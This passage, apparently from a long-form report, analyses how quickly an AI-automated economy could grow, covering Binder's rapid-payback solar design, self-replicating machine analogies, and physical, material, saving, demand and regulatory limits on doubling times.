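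Binder's calculation for an all-electric America avoids this problem. If solar farms supplied all the energy that industry now gets from fossil fuels, the power industry's payback time would rise from 30 days to 19 months. That alone would limit the growth rate to 0.64 a year. With every other industry growing too, the limit would fall to 0.48, compared with 1.15 under the present energy mix.

This reduction is much larger than the one in Binder's earlier tables, where replacing fossil fuels and mining poorer ores together lowered the emergency growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.70. The two calculations presumably assume very different costs for clean power. If the later one is right, the roughly yearly doubling that Binder expects would need either fossil fuels or better solar technology than today's. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while, but Binder warns that burning them would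 emit vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before reserves ran out.

### How little energy could a panel take?

The energy in a panel is its mass multiplied by the energy needed to make each kilogram, and physics sets a minimum for both.

Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen. Separating them takes at least 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron, whatever process a steelmaker uses. This minimum is the change in Gibbs free energy, the least work needed to turn one set of substances into another at a given temperature and pressure.

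| Material | Energy used now (MJ per kg) | Minimum (MJ per kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

The figures for current energy use include the fuel burned in power stations. Aluminium smelters use a lot of electricity, so they look further from the minimum than they are. The world's best plants use only about twice the minimum for either iron or aluminium, and decades of effort have barely changed that. Getting closer usually takes more elaborate equipment, which takes energy to build.

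For other materials, the minimum is a poor guide to what engineers can achieve. Copper's minimum is below zero because its sulphide ores release energy when they react with oxygen. But miners process about 200 tons of rock for each ton of copper, and crushing that rock takes far more energy than the chemistry. Titanium producers still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

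If energy per kilogram can fall only a few times further, most of the improvement has to come from using fewer kilograms. Today's panels leave a lot of room for this. Philipps and Warmuth report that a typical panel weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, with glass making up two-thirds of the weight and the silicon that generates the electricity less than 3%. Most of the non-silicon mass protects the silicon outdoors for decades.

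Gradual improvement would not get payback down to days. Over the past 24 years, payback time has fallen 15.7% with each doubling of the total number of panels ever made. At that pace, cutting it from a year to ten days would take about 21 more doublings, or two million times as many panels as the world has made so far. Binder instead trades durability for faster payback, designing every component to last just one year. Making panels last 25 years has little advantage when the system grows so fast that most of them are only weeks old.

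### The design

Binder chose solar power mainly for practical reasons. Fossil fuels and nuclear reactors could in principle also pay back their energy in days to weeks, but fossil fuels are finite, and reactors are large projects that take a long time to build. Wind and hydroelectric power are too limited in scale.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine rolls out over the ground and pins down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. In this arrangement, called a tandem cell, the upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. Thin coatings keep out moisture.

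A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams, less than a hundredth of the weight of a panel today. Binder assumes it turns 25% of sunlight into electricity. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, and in 28 hours it would generate as much energy as it took to make. About half of that manufacturing energy goes into the plastic, and only 7% into the perovskite.

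Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare. The converter raises the voltage so that thinner aluminium lines on steel towers can carry the power over long distances to the factories. Its switches are made of silicon because crystals of silicon carbide, the better material, grow too slowly for a system that doubles this fast.

Iron-air batteries supply power at night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and the iron releases electricity as it rusts again. These batteries return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries. But lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage, and iron ore takes very little energy to mine. Building iron-air batteries still takes 3.8 MJ for each MJ they can store, partly because some of the first charge is permanently lost.

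| Distance from panels to factories | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next to each other | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

Storage shortens the payback time when power is sent over long distances. Without storage, a line has to carry a large peak at noon and nothing at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal as a line that carries the same energy steadily.

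When the factories are 1,000 km from the panels and the system includes storage, the film accounts for only 1.8 days of the 10.4-day payback time. Batteries account for 2.0 days, and cables, converters and transmission lines for the other 6.6. If the film were half as efficient as Binder assumes, the payback time would rise by only about two days. Building the factories within 100 km of the panels would cut it by more than five days.

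Even if making every material took only the minimum energy that chemistry allows, the payback time would be 3.4 days. Replacing the whole system every year would use only about 3% of its output.

### From a ten-day payback to a sixteen-day doubling

With a payback time of 10.4 days and nothing else to slow it down, the system would double every seven days. This estimate leaves out the delay between using energy and getting power back, and the energy needed to build the factories.

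Binder's supply delays are very short. With robots working nonstop and each material arriving just as the next step needs it, an average of 2.4 days passes between using energy and starting to get it back. For about two-thirds of the energy, the delay is one or two days, which covers installing the equipment and waiting for sunrise. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but those metals account for only about 4% of the energy. These delays lengthen the doubling time from seven days to nine.

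The factories matter more. The film needs chemical plants, and the transmission lines need aluminium smelters. A smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ to build. It produces 810 tons of aluminium a year, which takes about 62 million MJ, so it must run for 16 days before its aluminium has taken as much energy to make as the cell did.

Over twenty years of use, the energy used to build a cell would add little to the energy needed per tonne of aluminium. But in an economy that doubles every two weeks, most cells are only a few weeks old and have not yet made much aluminium. Their average age is one divided by the growth rate, so faster growth means that the energy used to build each cell is spread over less aluminium.

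Binder captures this in an equation for the growth rate g:

g × (P + F × g) = 1

P, the payback time without factories, is 10.4 days. To find F, Binder multiplies the days each production step adds to P by the days its plant must run to use as much energy as it took to build, then adds up the results. Aluminium smelting adds 3.0 days to P and its cells must run for 16 days, so it contributes 46 days squared to F. The total is 154 days squared.

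The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or 20 per year. At that rate, the energy used to build the factories raises the effective payback time from 10.4 to 18.7 days, and the system doubles every 13 days.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The power system alone | 35 | 7 days |
| The power system and its supply delays | 29 | 9 days |
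| The power system and its factories, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
| The power system, its factories and all delays | 16 | 16 days |

(For 1,000 km of transmission with storage.)

The last row includes the time to build the factories. Binder assumes that most take two to three weeks, but that aluminium smelters and porcelain kilns take up to five because builders have to heat their linings slowly to keep them from cracking.

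| Design | Payback time | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next to factories, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Next to factories, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

(Both doubling times include the energy in the factories.)

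The design with the shortest payback time, 1.7 days, would double in little more than a day if payback time were the only limit. Including the factories lengthens that to nearly a week, partly because factories without storage can run only in daylight, so the economy needs more of them.

These doubling times assume that all the factories are in one place. If materials have to travel between factories, energy spent early in the production chain takes longer to result in new solar power. Most materials make two or three journeys before they reach the solar field. Binder calculates that even with a twelve-day delay on every journey, all four designs would double in ten days to a month.

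### How well does the estimate hold up?

Two to three weeks is far less than the six months to a year that the fastest large factories take to build today. If Binder's factories took six months, and their builders used energy evenly over that time, the same equation would give a doubling time of about 33 days instead of 16. If they took a year, it would be about seven weeks. The doubling time increases much less than the construction time because the factories are so light that they account for only part of the energy.

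That lightness is uncertain. Binder had the AI model Claude work out the lightest plant that could carry out each of 36 processes for a year. Most of the largest plants come out up to six times lighter than the equipment that similar American industries use for the same flow of energy, but two come out heavier. The transport fleet comes out 19 times lighter, partly because today's trucks are parked for much of the day.

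As a check, Binder recalculated the growth rate using the amount of capital American industries have now. Without delays, the system would then double every 32 days. Adding six months to build each factory would lengthen the doubling time to very roughly two months. Even on this much more cautious estimate, the power system would grow about eight times as fast as an automated economy could with today's solar technology.

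Delays in the power grid could slow doubling more. High-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more to build, and large transformers take two to four years to arrive, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. Binder allows a day and a half to put up an overhead line. Much of the present delay comes from permits, lawsuits and full order books, which the physical estimate leaves out. But if invested energy took an average of a year to start producing power, whatever the cause, the doubling time would be more than three months. Doubling every month would require an average delay of less than about 50 days.

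A more basic uncertainty is whether the panels would work. Silicon made up about 98% of world solar production in 2024. Tandem cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, so 25% for a finished panel is plausible, and the best commercial silicon panels are already close to that. But nobody has shown that a film this thin can be produced on an enormous scale and survive a year of wind, rain and heat. A one-year lifetime would at least be quick to test, whereas the makers of conventional panels can't wait 25 years for results.

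The battery design relies on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. This probably matters less, since Binder estimates a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

Bad weather might be a bigger problem. The energy in the batteries implies about twelve hours of storage, enough for a night but not for several cloudy days. Each extra day of storage would add about four days to the payback time. Factories could instead shut down when the batteries ran out, but then they would produce less.

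The 16-day figure also assumes that the system uses all of its power to expand. If it doubled every month instead, it would need about 35% of its output for growth, leaving nearly two-thirds for everything else.

The design itself has received little published discussion. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, argue that people who predict rapid technological change should work out in detail how hard particular technologies would be to build, with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder's energy design is the only public example they can think of. They argue that this kind of "exploratory engineering" can show whether a plausible route to a technology exists, but not when anyone will build it. They also admit that their successful past examples are selected, and that the record might look much worse if it included every failure.

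They want analysts to vary the assumptions about AI and see how the results change. That would be especially useful here, because Binder assumes robots are abundant and the engineering is finished. Neither Denain and Ho nor Grilo checks the individual components, and an independent engineer might find that some need to be much heavier.

### Energy is only one industry

Even if every component worked, the design would set only an upper limit on growth. Binder's equation includes the energy needed to build smelters and chemical plants but leaves out many of the machines that make their parts. It also treats robots as plentiful.

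Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, because their equipment can also quickly make up for the resources used to build it. Robots, vehicles and silicon chips are more likely to slow it, because they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. Their minimum mass and energy are therefore a much poorer guide to how quickly factories could make them. For example, chips and window glass are both made mainly from silica, but chips take months to make in some of the world's most complicated factories.

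With present production methods, these other industries would limit growth far more than an energy system that doubles in two weeks. Even with free energy, the economy could double only once every five and a half months. For the whole economy to double in weeks, engineers would have to redesign machine tools, robots and chip factories as drastically as Binder redesigned the solar panel.

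## Could self-copying machines go faster, and when would the Earth run out of room?

Some bacteria copy all their own machinery in about two hours, so no law of physics rules out an economy that doubles in weeks. But bacteria don't make steel, chips or power lines, and nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw materials. Growth that fast also could not last long on Earth. The world uses about 18 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power, and Binder estimates that solar panels on all the land would supply about 6,000 TW. Energy use could therefore double 8.4 times, which would take a little over eight months at one doubling a month.

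### How fast do living things reproduce?

| Organism | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Cyanobacteria, fastest strain | 1.9 hours |
| Cyanobacteria, most widely used strain | 5–6 hours |
| Duckweed, fastest species | 29 hours |
| Fruit flies | days |
| House flies | 3.7–5.9 days |
| Rats | 6 weeks |

Cyanobacteria are bacteria that live on sunlight. The 1.9-hour figure, a record at the time, comes from *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis*, and *Toward Sustainability* gives the slower figure. Duckweed is a tiny floating plant, and the 29-hour figure for one species comes from *The World Smallest Plants (Wolffia Sp.) as Potential Species*. Davidson and Hadshar made the estimates for fruit flies and rats in the Forethought note.

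The shortest doubling times require ideal conditions. The record-setting cyanobacteria grew at 41°C under constant light, with about 70 times as much carbon dioxide as ordinary air. One species of duckweed can double in about 30 hours, but it took more than four days in *Growth Variation Among Thai Duckweed Species Under Axenic Conditions*, and a larger species took two weeks or more.

Small size is the main reason microbes grow so quickly. A cell takes in materials through its surface, and a smaller cell has more surface for each gram of contents. Molecules also have less distance to travel inside it. A dissolved molecule drifts a thousandth of a millimetre, roughly the width of a bacterium, in about a millisecond, but needs more than half a day to drift a centimetre. Everything a cyanobacterium uses is already around it, so it needs no mines or power lines. In Binder's fast solar design,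 by contrast, cables, converters and transmission lines account for more than half of the energy payback time.

Flies also double quickly, but they do it by having many offspring. In the fastest-growing population in *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table*, a generation took 24 days, but each fly left 89 successors. That is about 6.5 doublings per generation, or one every 3.7 days. A factory that took 24 days to build could support equally fast growth only if it then produced dozens of complete factories within a few weeks.

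Larger and more complicated organisms generally reproduce more slowly, and an industrial economy is more complicated than any organism. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman accepts this pattern but attributes much of it to food. Wild animals spend most of their energy finding food, whereas farm chickens with unlimited feed grow far larger than wild adults in six weeks. People also need years of learning, while a trained AI can be copied immediately. These are good reasons to think machines could reproduce faster than large animals. But a chip factory can't make all its own parts the way a chicken does from feed, because it depends on equipment from hundreds of other factories.

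Davidson and Hadshar compare self-copying machines to fruit flies and rats because these animals have brains, so machines like them might be able to do complicated work. They treat doubling in days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. Some of their readers objected that it should be a lower bound, since engineers can often do better than evolution. The analogy doesn't really support either bound, because evolution didn't select for copying steel mills quickly, and flies don't build them. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that nobody can program a fruit fly to follow arbitrary instructions.

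Another suggestion is to breed biological robots as quickly as insects reproduce and have them build ordinary factories. That could provide a lot of labour very fast, but the factories would still need metal, machine tools and chips.

### What have people proposed, and what have they built?

In the 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. It would follow a stored description to build a second machine, then copy the description and pass it on. In 1980 a NASA study group applied this idea to a factory on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would mine the lunar soil and build a copy of itself in about a year, with Earth supplying parts too hard to make on the Moon, such as computer chips. One year is close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, although the NASA group designed one compact factory and Binder used statistics for a whole country.

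K. Eric Drexler proposed much smaller and faster machines. *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes an "assembler" of about a billion atoms that would place a million atoms per second, and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Drexler's more technical *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a manufacturing system weighing about a kilogram that could make its own weight in products in roughly an hour. Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA study, later surveyed dozens of such ideas with Ralph Merkle in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They emphasise that a replicator does not have to be self-sufficient, because it can receive instructions and finished parts from outside.

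The machines people have built rely heavily on such help. In 2005 researchers at Cornell University demonstrated a robot of four motorised cubes that assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, but they had to supply the finished cubes. The RepRap, a 3D printer that first reproduced in 2008, could print about half its own parts, not counting fasteners, and a person had to put them together. Researchers have been able to position single atoms since 1989, but Drexler's assembler would have to place a million a second and build a working machine out of them.

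A copying time therefore means little without a list of what the machine is given ready-made. The Cornell robot copied itself quickly because people had already done the hard work of making its parts.

Even a working assembler would need energy. Binder argues that nanotechnology would face the same limits as ordinary batteries and power lines, because the same chemical bonds and electrical resistance would apply. If assemblers stored power overnight and sent it across a country, their energy supply would still take weeks to double. If they used all their power where they collected it, energy alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

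### Would practice make copying faster?

Machines might also reach weekly doubling gradually. The cost of a product tends to fall by a steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number can grow twice as fast.

In the collected studies, production has to double 1 to 10 times to halve costs in the chemical industry, 1 to 2.5 times in hardware, and 2 to 10 times in energy. The figure for the whole economy is 3. The estimate adopted for robots is 1 to 5, which means each doubling of production cuts costs by 13% to 50%.

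They then ask how many doublings there is room for. When they wrote, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If each robot used 100 watts, like a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, or two for every three square metres of land. That would be a billion times as many as manufacturers had made, which would take 30 doublings.

| Doublings of production needed to halve costs | Doubling time for robots, after 30 doublings | Doubling time for established industries, after 4 doublings |
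| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 9 hours | 5 months |
| 5 | 6 days | 7 months |
| 10 | 6 weeks | 9 months |

(Both start from a doubling time of one year.)

Nothing could build a robot factory in 0.03 seconds, so the curve must stop applying long before 30 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar conclude only that robots could reach the speeds inferred from biology before the Earth ran out of room, and they don't take the 0.03-second figure literally.

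Established industries have far less room to learn than new ones. Robot makers have made so few robots that their total past production can double many times, but steelmakers have been making steel for over a century. An industry that has always grown 3% a year has made about 34 years' worth of its current output. If its output starts to double every year, its total past production will take 4.6 years to double. By the time its output has grown 333-fold, roughly the expansion from 18 to 6,000 TW, its total past production will have doubled only about four times. If it learned at the whole economy's rate, its doubling time would then be about five months.

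Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation leaves out physical capital other than robots, and that one type of that capital with a less favourable curve could slow everything.

Copying times estimated from prices can also be wrong, because a robot's price can fall through lower profits or cheaper design work, without any reduction in the equipment needed to make it. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that solar panels cost about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s and about $1 today, and that another roughly tenfold improvement could let energy production double every month. But with each doubling of production, solar prices have fallen by 20% or more and the energy payback time by only 15.7%.

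The curves also may not separate the effects of production from those of time. Past production usually grew over decades, which gave engineers time to watch products wear out and scientists elsewhere time to make discoveries. A hundredfold increase in production over seven months would leave much less time for either. Some of the figures Davidson and Hadshar use, including the one for the whole economy, measure research spending instead of production, so they must assume that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

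On the other hand, AI engineers might learn much more than people do from each machine they build. We can't infer how much more from past curves. I trust a detailed design like Binder's more than a curve extended over 30 doublings, because an engineer can at least check the design's parts.

### How many doublings does the Earth allow?

How fast an economy can grow and how large it can get are separate questions. Under good conditions, a few duckweed plants can double in a day or so, but once they cover the pond, the daily harvest levels off at about 100 grams of fresh duckweed per square metre.

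Binder gets 6,000 TW by assuming that every square metre of land delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night. That is optimistic, because it applies the output of a sunny site to Antarctica, mountains and forests, and leaves no land for farms or cities. But using much less land would end the growth only a few doublings sooner.

| Where the panels go | Power | Doublings from 18 TW |
| --- | --- | --- |
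| A tenth of all land | 600 TW | 5.1 |
| A third of all land, about the area of the world's deserts | 2,000 TW | 6.8 |
| All land | 6,000 TW | 8.4 |
| All land and sea | 20,000 TW | 10.1 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth, with no losses | 170,000 TW | 13.2 |

(The first four rows assume 40 watts per square metre.)

Covering all the land would take more than eight years at one doubling a year. If doublings came monthly, builders would cover half the land in the final month, or an area the size of Algeria every day. Growth would almost certainly slow before then because the remaining sites would be worse.

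Space offers much more room. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy as the Earth receives, enough for another 31 doublings. At one doubling a month, that would last less than three years. Spacecraft also take months to reach the nearest planets, so an economy that depended on shipments between planets could hardly double every month.

### How much would waste heat warm the planet?

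Nuclear power needs little land, but it adds heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics and the Earth's finite heat capacity will become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades.

Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, 6,000 TW is 11.8 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, or roughly 0.8°C for each watt per square metre. If heat from power use has the same effect, 6,000 TW would warm the planet by roughly 9°C.

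| Power from fuel or reactors | Doublings from 18 TW | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 TW | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03°C |
| 100 TW | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.2°C |
| 600 TW | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.9°C |
| 1,900 TW | 6.7 | 3.7 | 3°C |
| 6,000 TW | 8.4 | 11.8 | 9°C |

(Warming from carbon dioxide would come on top of this.)

Solar power is different, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing more light than the surface they cover. If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, then under average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel adds 50 watts of heat, more than the 40 watts of electricity it delivers. Over dark forest or ocean, it would add very little.

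Most of the warming would take decades because the oceans heat up slowly, so an economy that doubled every month could reach a dangerous size well before most of the warming occurred. Engineers could try to cancel the heat by reflecting more sunlight, but offsetting 11.8 watts per square metre would require reflecting about 5% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs.

Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* that such constraints rule out explosive growth altogether. He points out that computers must give off heat when they erase information, and that efficiency gains tend to encourage people to use more computing. Both points are sound, but he does not estimate how much growth they allow. By the estimate above, energy use could grow more than thirtyfold before its heat warmed the planet by 1°C, so heat limits the final size of the economy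 much more than the speed of the first few doublings.

### Which materials would run out first?

Binder also calculated how much of each element the fast solar design would need. Dividing today's reserves of each element by that amount gives the size at which those reserves would run out.

| Material | Solar power that would use up today's reserves | Doublings from 18 TW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | 60 TW | 1.8 |
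| Iodine | 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 4.9 |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |
| Iron | 3,200 TW | 7.5 |

Reserves are only the deposits that miners can profitably extract now, so they are not absolute limits. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design the light-absorbing layer without caesium. But the panels last only a year, so the system would have to recycle nearly everything. Otherwise it would need the same amount of new material every year just to stay the same size.

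Copper illustrates how mining gets harder. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment and buildings means mining about as much copper as people have mined so far. Miners have used up the richest ores, and average grades have fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. When the grade halves, miners have to process twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper.

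| Size of the economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Capital needed per ton of copper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

These estimates, from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, probably can't be extended much further. In rock that contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would switch to aluminium long before mining such rock. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper wire to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust.

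Poorer ores would barely slow growth, because mining is a small part of what an expanding economy needs. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, Binder's emergency growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. The same increase for oil and gas would cut it to 0.41.

Binder expects a real shortage only of oil. About half of the world's recoverable oil is already gone. Doubling the capital stock would take 700 billion to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take more than is left. Natural gas could support an economy perhaps eight to ten times as large, and coal a much larger one, though burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

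Davidson and Hadshar doubt that materials will hold back growth, because shortages have never capped GDP growth. People found substitutes, used less or mined poorer ores. This record is reassuring about a slow expansion, when people have decades to adjust, but if the solar design doubled every month, it would use up today's caesium reserves in less than two months.

### Could value keep rising after energy use stops?

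Once land or heat stopped energy use from growing, the value of output could still grow if people got more from each unit of energy. Some industries have little room for this. The best iron and aluminium plants could at most double their output per unit of energy, because they already use close to the minimum that the chemistry requires.

Computing has more room to grow. The AI server in Binder's model uses about 400 watts to do the work of a human brain, which runs on 20 watts. Chips as efficient as the brain would provide twenty times as much computing from the same power, or 4.3 doublings. Better software could add more, and new medicines or designs can be worth far more than old ones without taking more energy to make.

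But goods that need a lot of energy would then become the bottleneck, much as human tasks do under partial automation. Suppose energy accounts for 5% of costs when its supply stops growing, and everything else becomes almost unlimited. By the same formula as for tasks, output could rise at most 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, or 3.6-fold if it is 0.3. Using energy more efficiently would raise these limits in proportion.

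Shulman expects people to spend a growing share of their money on whatever becomes plentiful most slowly. If skilled mental work became a million times more abundant and energy only a thousand times, legal advice would become extremely cheap compared with toast. Growth would then depend increasingly on goods that need energy, as with Baumol's cost disease.

The world has recently cut its energy use per unit of output by roughly 1–2% a year. At that pace, the value of output from a fixed energy supply would double every 35 to 70 years. AI could speed this up a great deal, but doubling the value every month with the same energy supply would require halving the energy used per unit of output every month. After a year, each unit would have to use less than a four-thousandth of the energy it used at the start.

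## Would savers, buyers and governments let output grow that fast?

Even if machines could double output in weeks, people would have to want that much growth and allow it. Ordinary preferences about saving would probably cut growth to about half the maximum. Permits and land disputes could slow it much more, because each delay would hold back so much output in an economy growing that fast.

### How much would people reinvest?

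The von Neumann growth rate assumes that all surplus output goes into new capital, but people also want to consume some of it. Economists estimate how they would divide it with the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (return on capital − impatience) ÷ aversion to uneven consumption

In a fully automated economy, the return on capital is the maximum growth rate, because capital grows at that rate when all returns are reinvested. Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future because they dislike waiting or might not live to enjoy it. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people consume more. If it is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

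A dollar that people invest grows, but they will be richer when they spend it, so each dollar will be worth less to them. Under the rule, they invest until the growth just makes up for both this lower value and their impatience.

Suppose capital returns 0.95 a year, Binder's rate for plants that never stop. With impatience of 0.10 and an aversion of 1.5 to uneven consumption over time, people would choose growth of (0.95 − 0.10) ÷ 1.5, or 0.57 a year. They would reinvest 60% of the surplus, so output would double every 15 months instead of every nine.

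| How plants run | Maximum growth rate | Chosen growth rate | Doubling time at the chosen rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As they do now | 0.45 | 0.23 | 3.0 years |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| Day and night, as in an emergency | 0.59 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

(Continuous rates per year, including construction lags.)

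These results come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in which chosen growth is between half and three-fifths of the maximum. Estimates of the aversion range from about 1 to 2. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. Impatience could also be unusually high if people feared war or some other catastrophe. If it were 30% a year, the emergency growth rate would fall to 0.19, and output would take 3.6 years to double.

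Saving preferences would not prevent monthly doubling if production methods were good enough. With the values in the example, people would choose to double output every month if the economy could double every 20 days. But this is a large extrapolation, because nobody has observed how people save when waiting a month could double their income.

Saving affects the first doubling less than later ones. In Binder's transition model, with plants running day and night and no construction lags, energy output takes a little under six years to double if reinvestment is capped at 20% of the economy's output. It takes 2.6 years with a 50% cap and 2.4 years with an 80% cap. The second doubling takes another 2.8 years with a 30% cap, but 1.9 years with a 50% cap.

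Reinvesting half of output would be unusual, but Singapore came close in the 1980s. In the model, households that reinvest 60–80% of output consume more within a few years than households that save little.

Automation could raise saving, because it would move income from workers to the owners of machines, who tend to be richer and save more. But Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which all investment comes from young workers' savings. When software takes over much of their work, wages fall by 25%, the capital stock shrinks by 65%, and national income ends up 4.2% lower than at the start. If workers save a much larger share of their wages, automation makes people permanently better off.

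### Who would buy the output?

High saving raises a different problem, because people don't buy things with the income they save. Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the machines supply 200 units, though they could supply 10,000.

In a numerical version, output starts at 100, and people spend 38 regardless of their income. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Average spending from each extra dollar of income is therefore 62 cents, so output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. If the workers' share of income falls to 5%, the average drops to 23.5 cents. Even if cheaper goods raise the fixed part of spending to 40, output falls to about 52.

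This result depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that cheaper goods barely increase spending. If the fixed part doubled to 76, output would hardly fall. The other is that nobody invests the owners' savings. When Imas adds investment, output can stay at 100 only if investment rises from 15% of output to more than half. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments. But factories that can copy themselves in a year would be very profitable investments if their output had buyers, so the savings that cause a slump on the island could instead pay for rapid growth.

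Imas also thinks output probably wouldn't shrink, because people keep finding new things to want and governments could give everyone a share of the income from capital. Weak demand could still keep growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

GDP includes machines used to make other machines, so it can grow even if nobody consumes more. Suppose investment is 20 out of 100 units of output and doubles every month, while consumption stays at 80. After three months, investment is 160 and total output is 240, more than double the starting level, entirely because producers have bought more equipment from each other.

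The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that this could not last. If owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving something like China's empty "ghost cities". Investors do need to expect a final buyer eventually, but faster growth shortens the wait. Ten doublings take less than a year if output doubles monthly, and twenty years if it doubles every two years. Investors could more easily ignore today's consumers in the faster case, and some final buyers might be governments that wanted weapons or spacecraft.

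People could also consume far more than they do now. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise GDP by orders of magnitude without any new technology. Enough demand for a hundredfold rise, or 6.6 doublings, would sustain growth for more than a decade if output doubled every two years, but for less than seven months if it doubled every month.

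Demand for particular goods runs out sooner. People have only 24 hours a day to use what they buy, and a collector with hundreds of cars can drive only one at a time. Imas gives the example of artificial light, which became 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much. A reader of the essay replied that light use per person had still risen about 13,000-fold. If that is roughly right, each person's light use doubled more than 13 times, while their real spending on it fell by about two-thirds.

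Limited appetite therefore restrains real GDP more than it restrains physical output. As in Trammell's example of food and string quartets, real GDP growth slows when people spend more of their money on things factories can't multiply, such as another person's attention or a house with a particular view, even while steel output could keep doubling.

### What could governments and neighbours block?

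Governments might try to slow growth from AI by restricting the largest training runs, banning AI from working unsupervised in courts or hospitals, or using copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu consider these measures and judge it "unlikely" that they would prevent growth above 30% a year. AI that could replace workers would be enormously valuable and could bring military advantages, so governments would have strong reasons to allow it. Enforcing a ban would also require more and more surveillance as training got cheaper.

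They expect regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They also cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology from other countries by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

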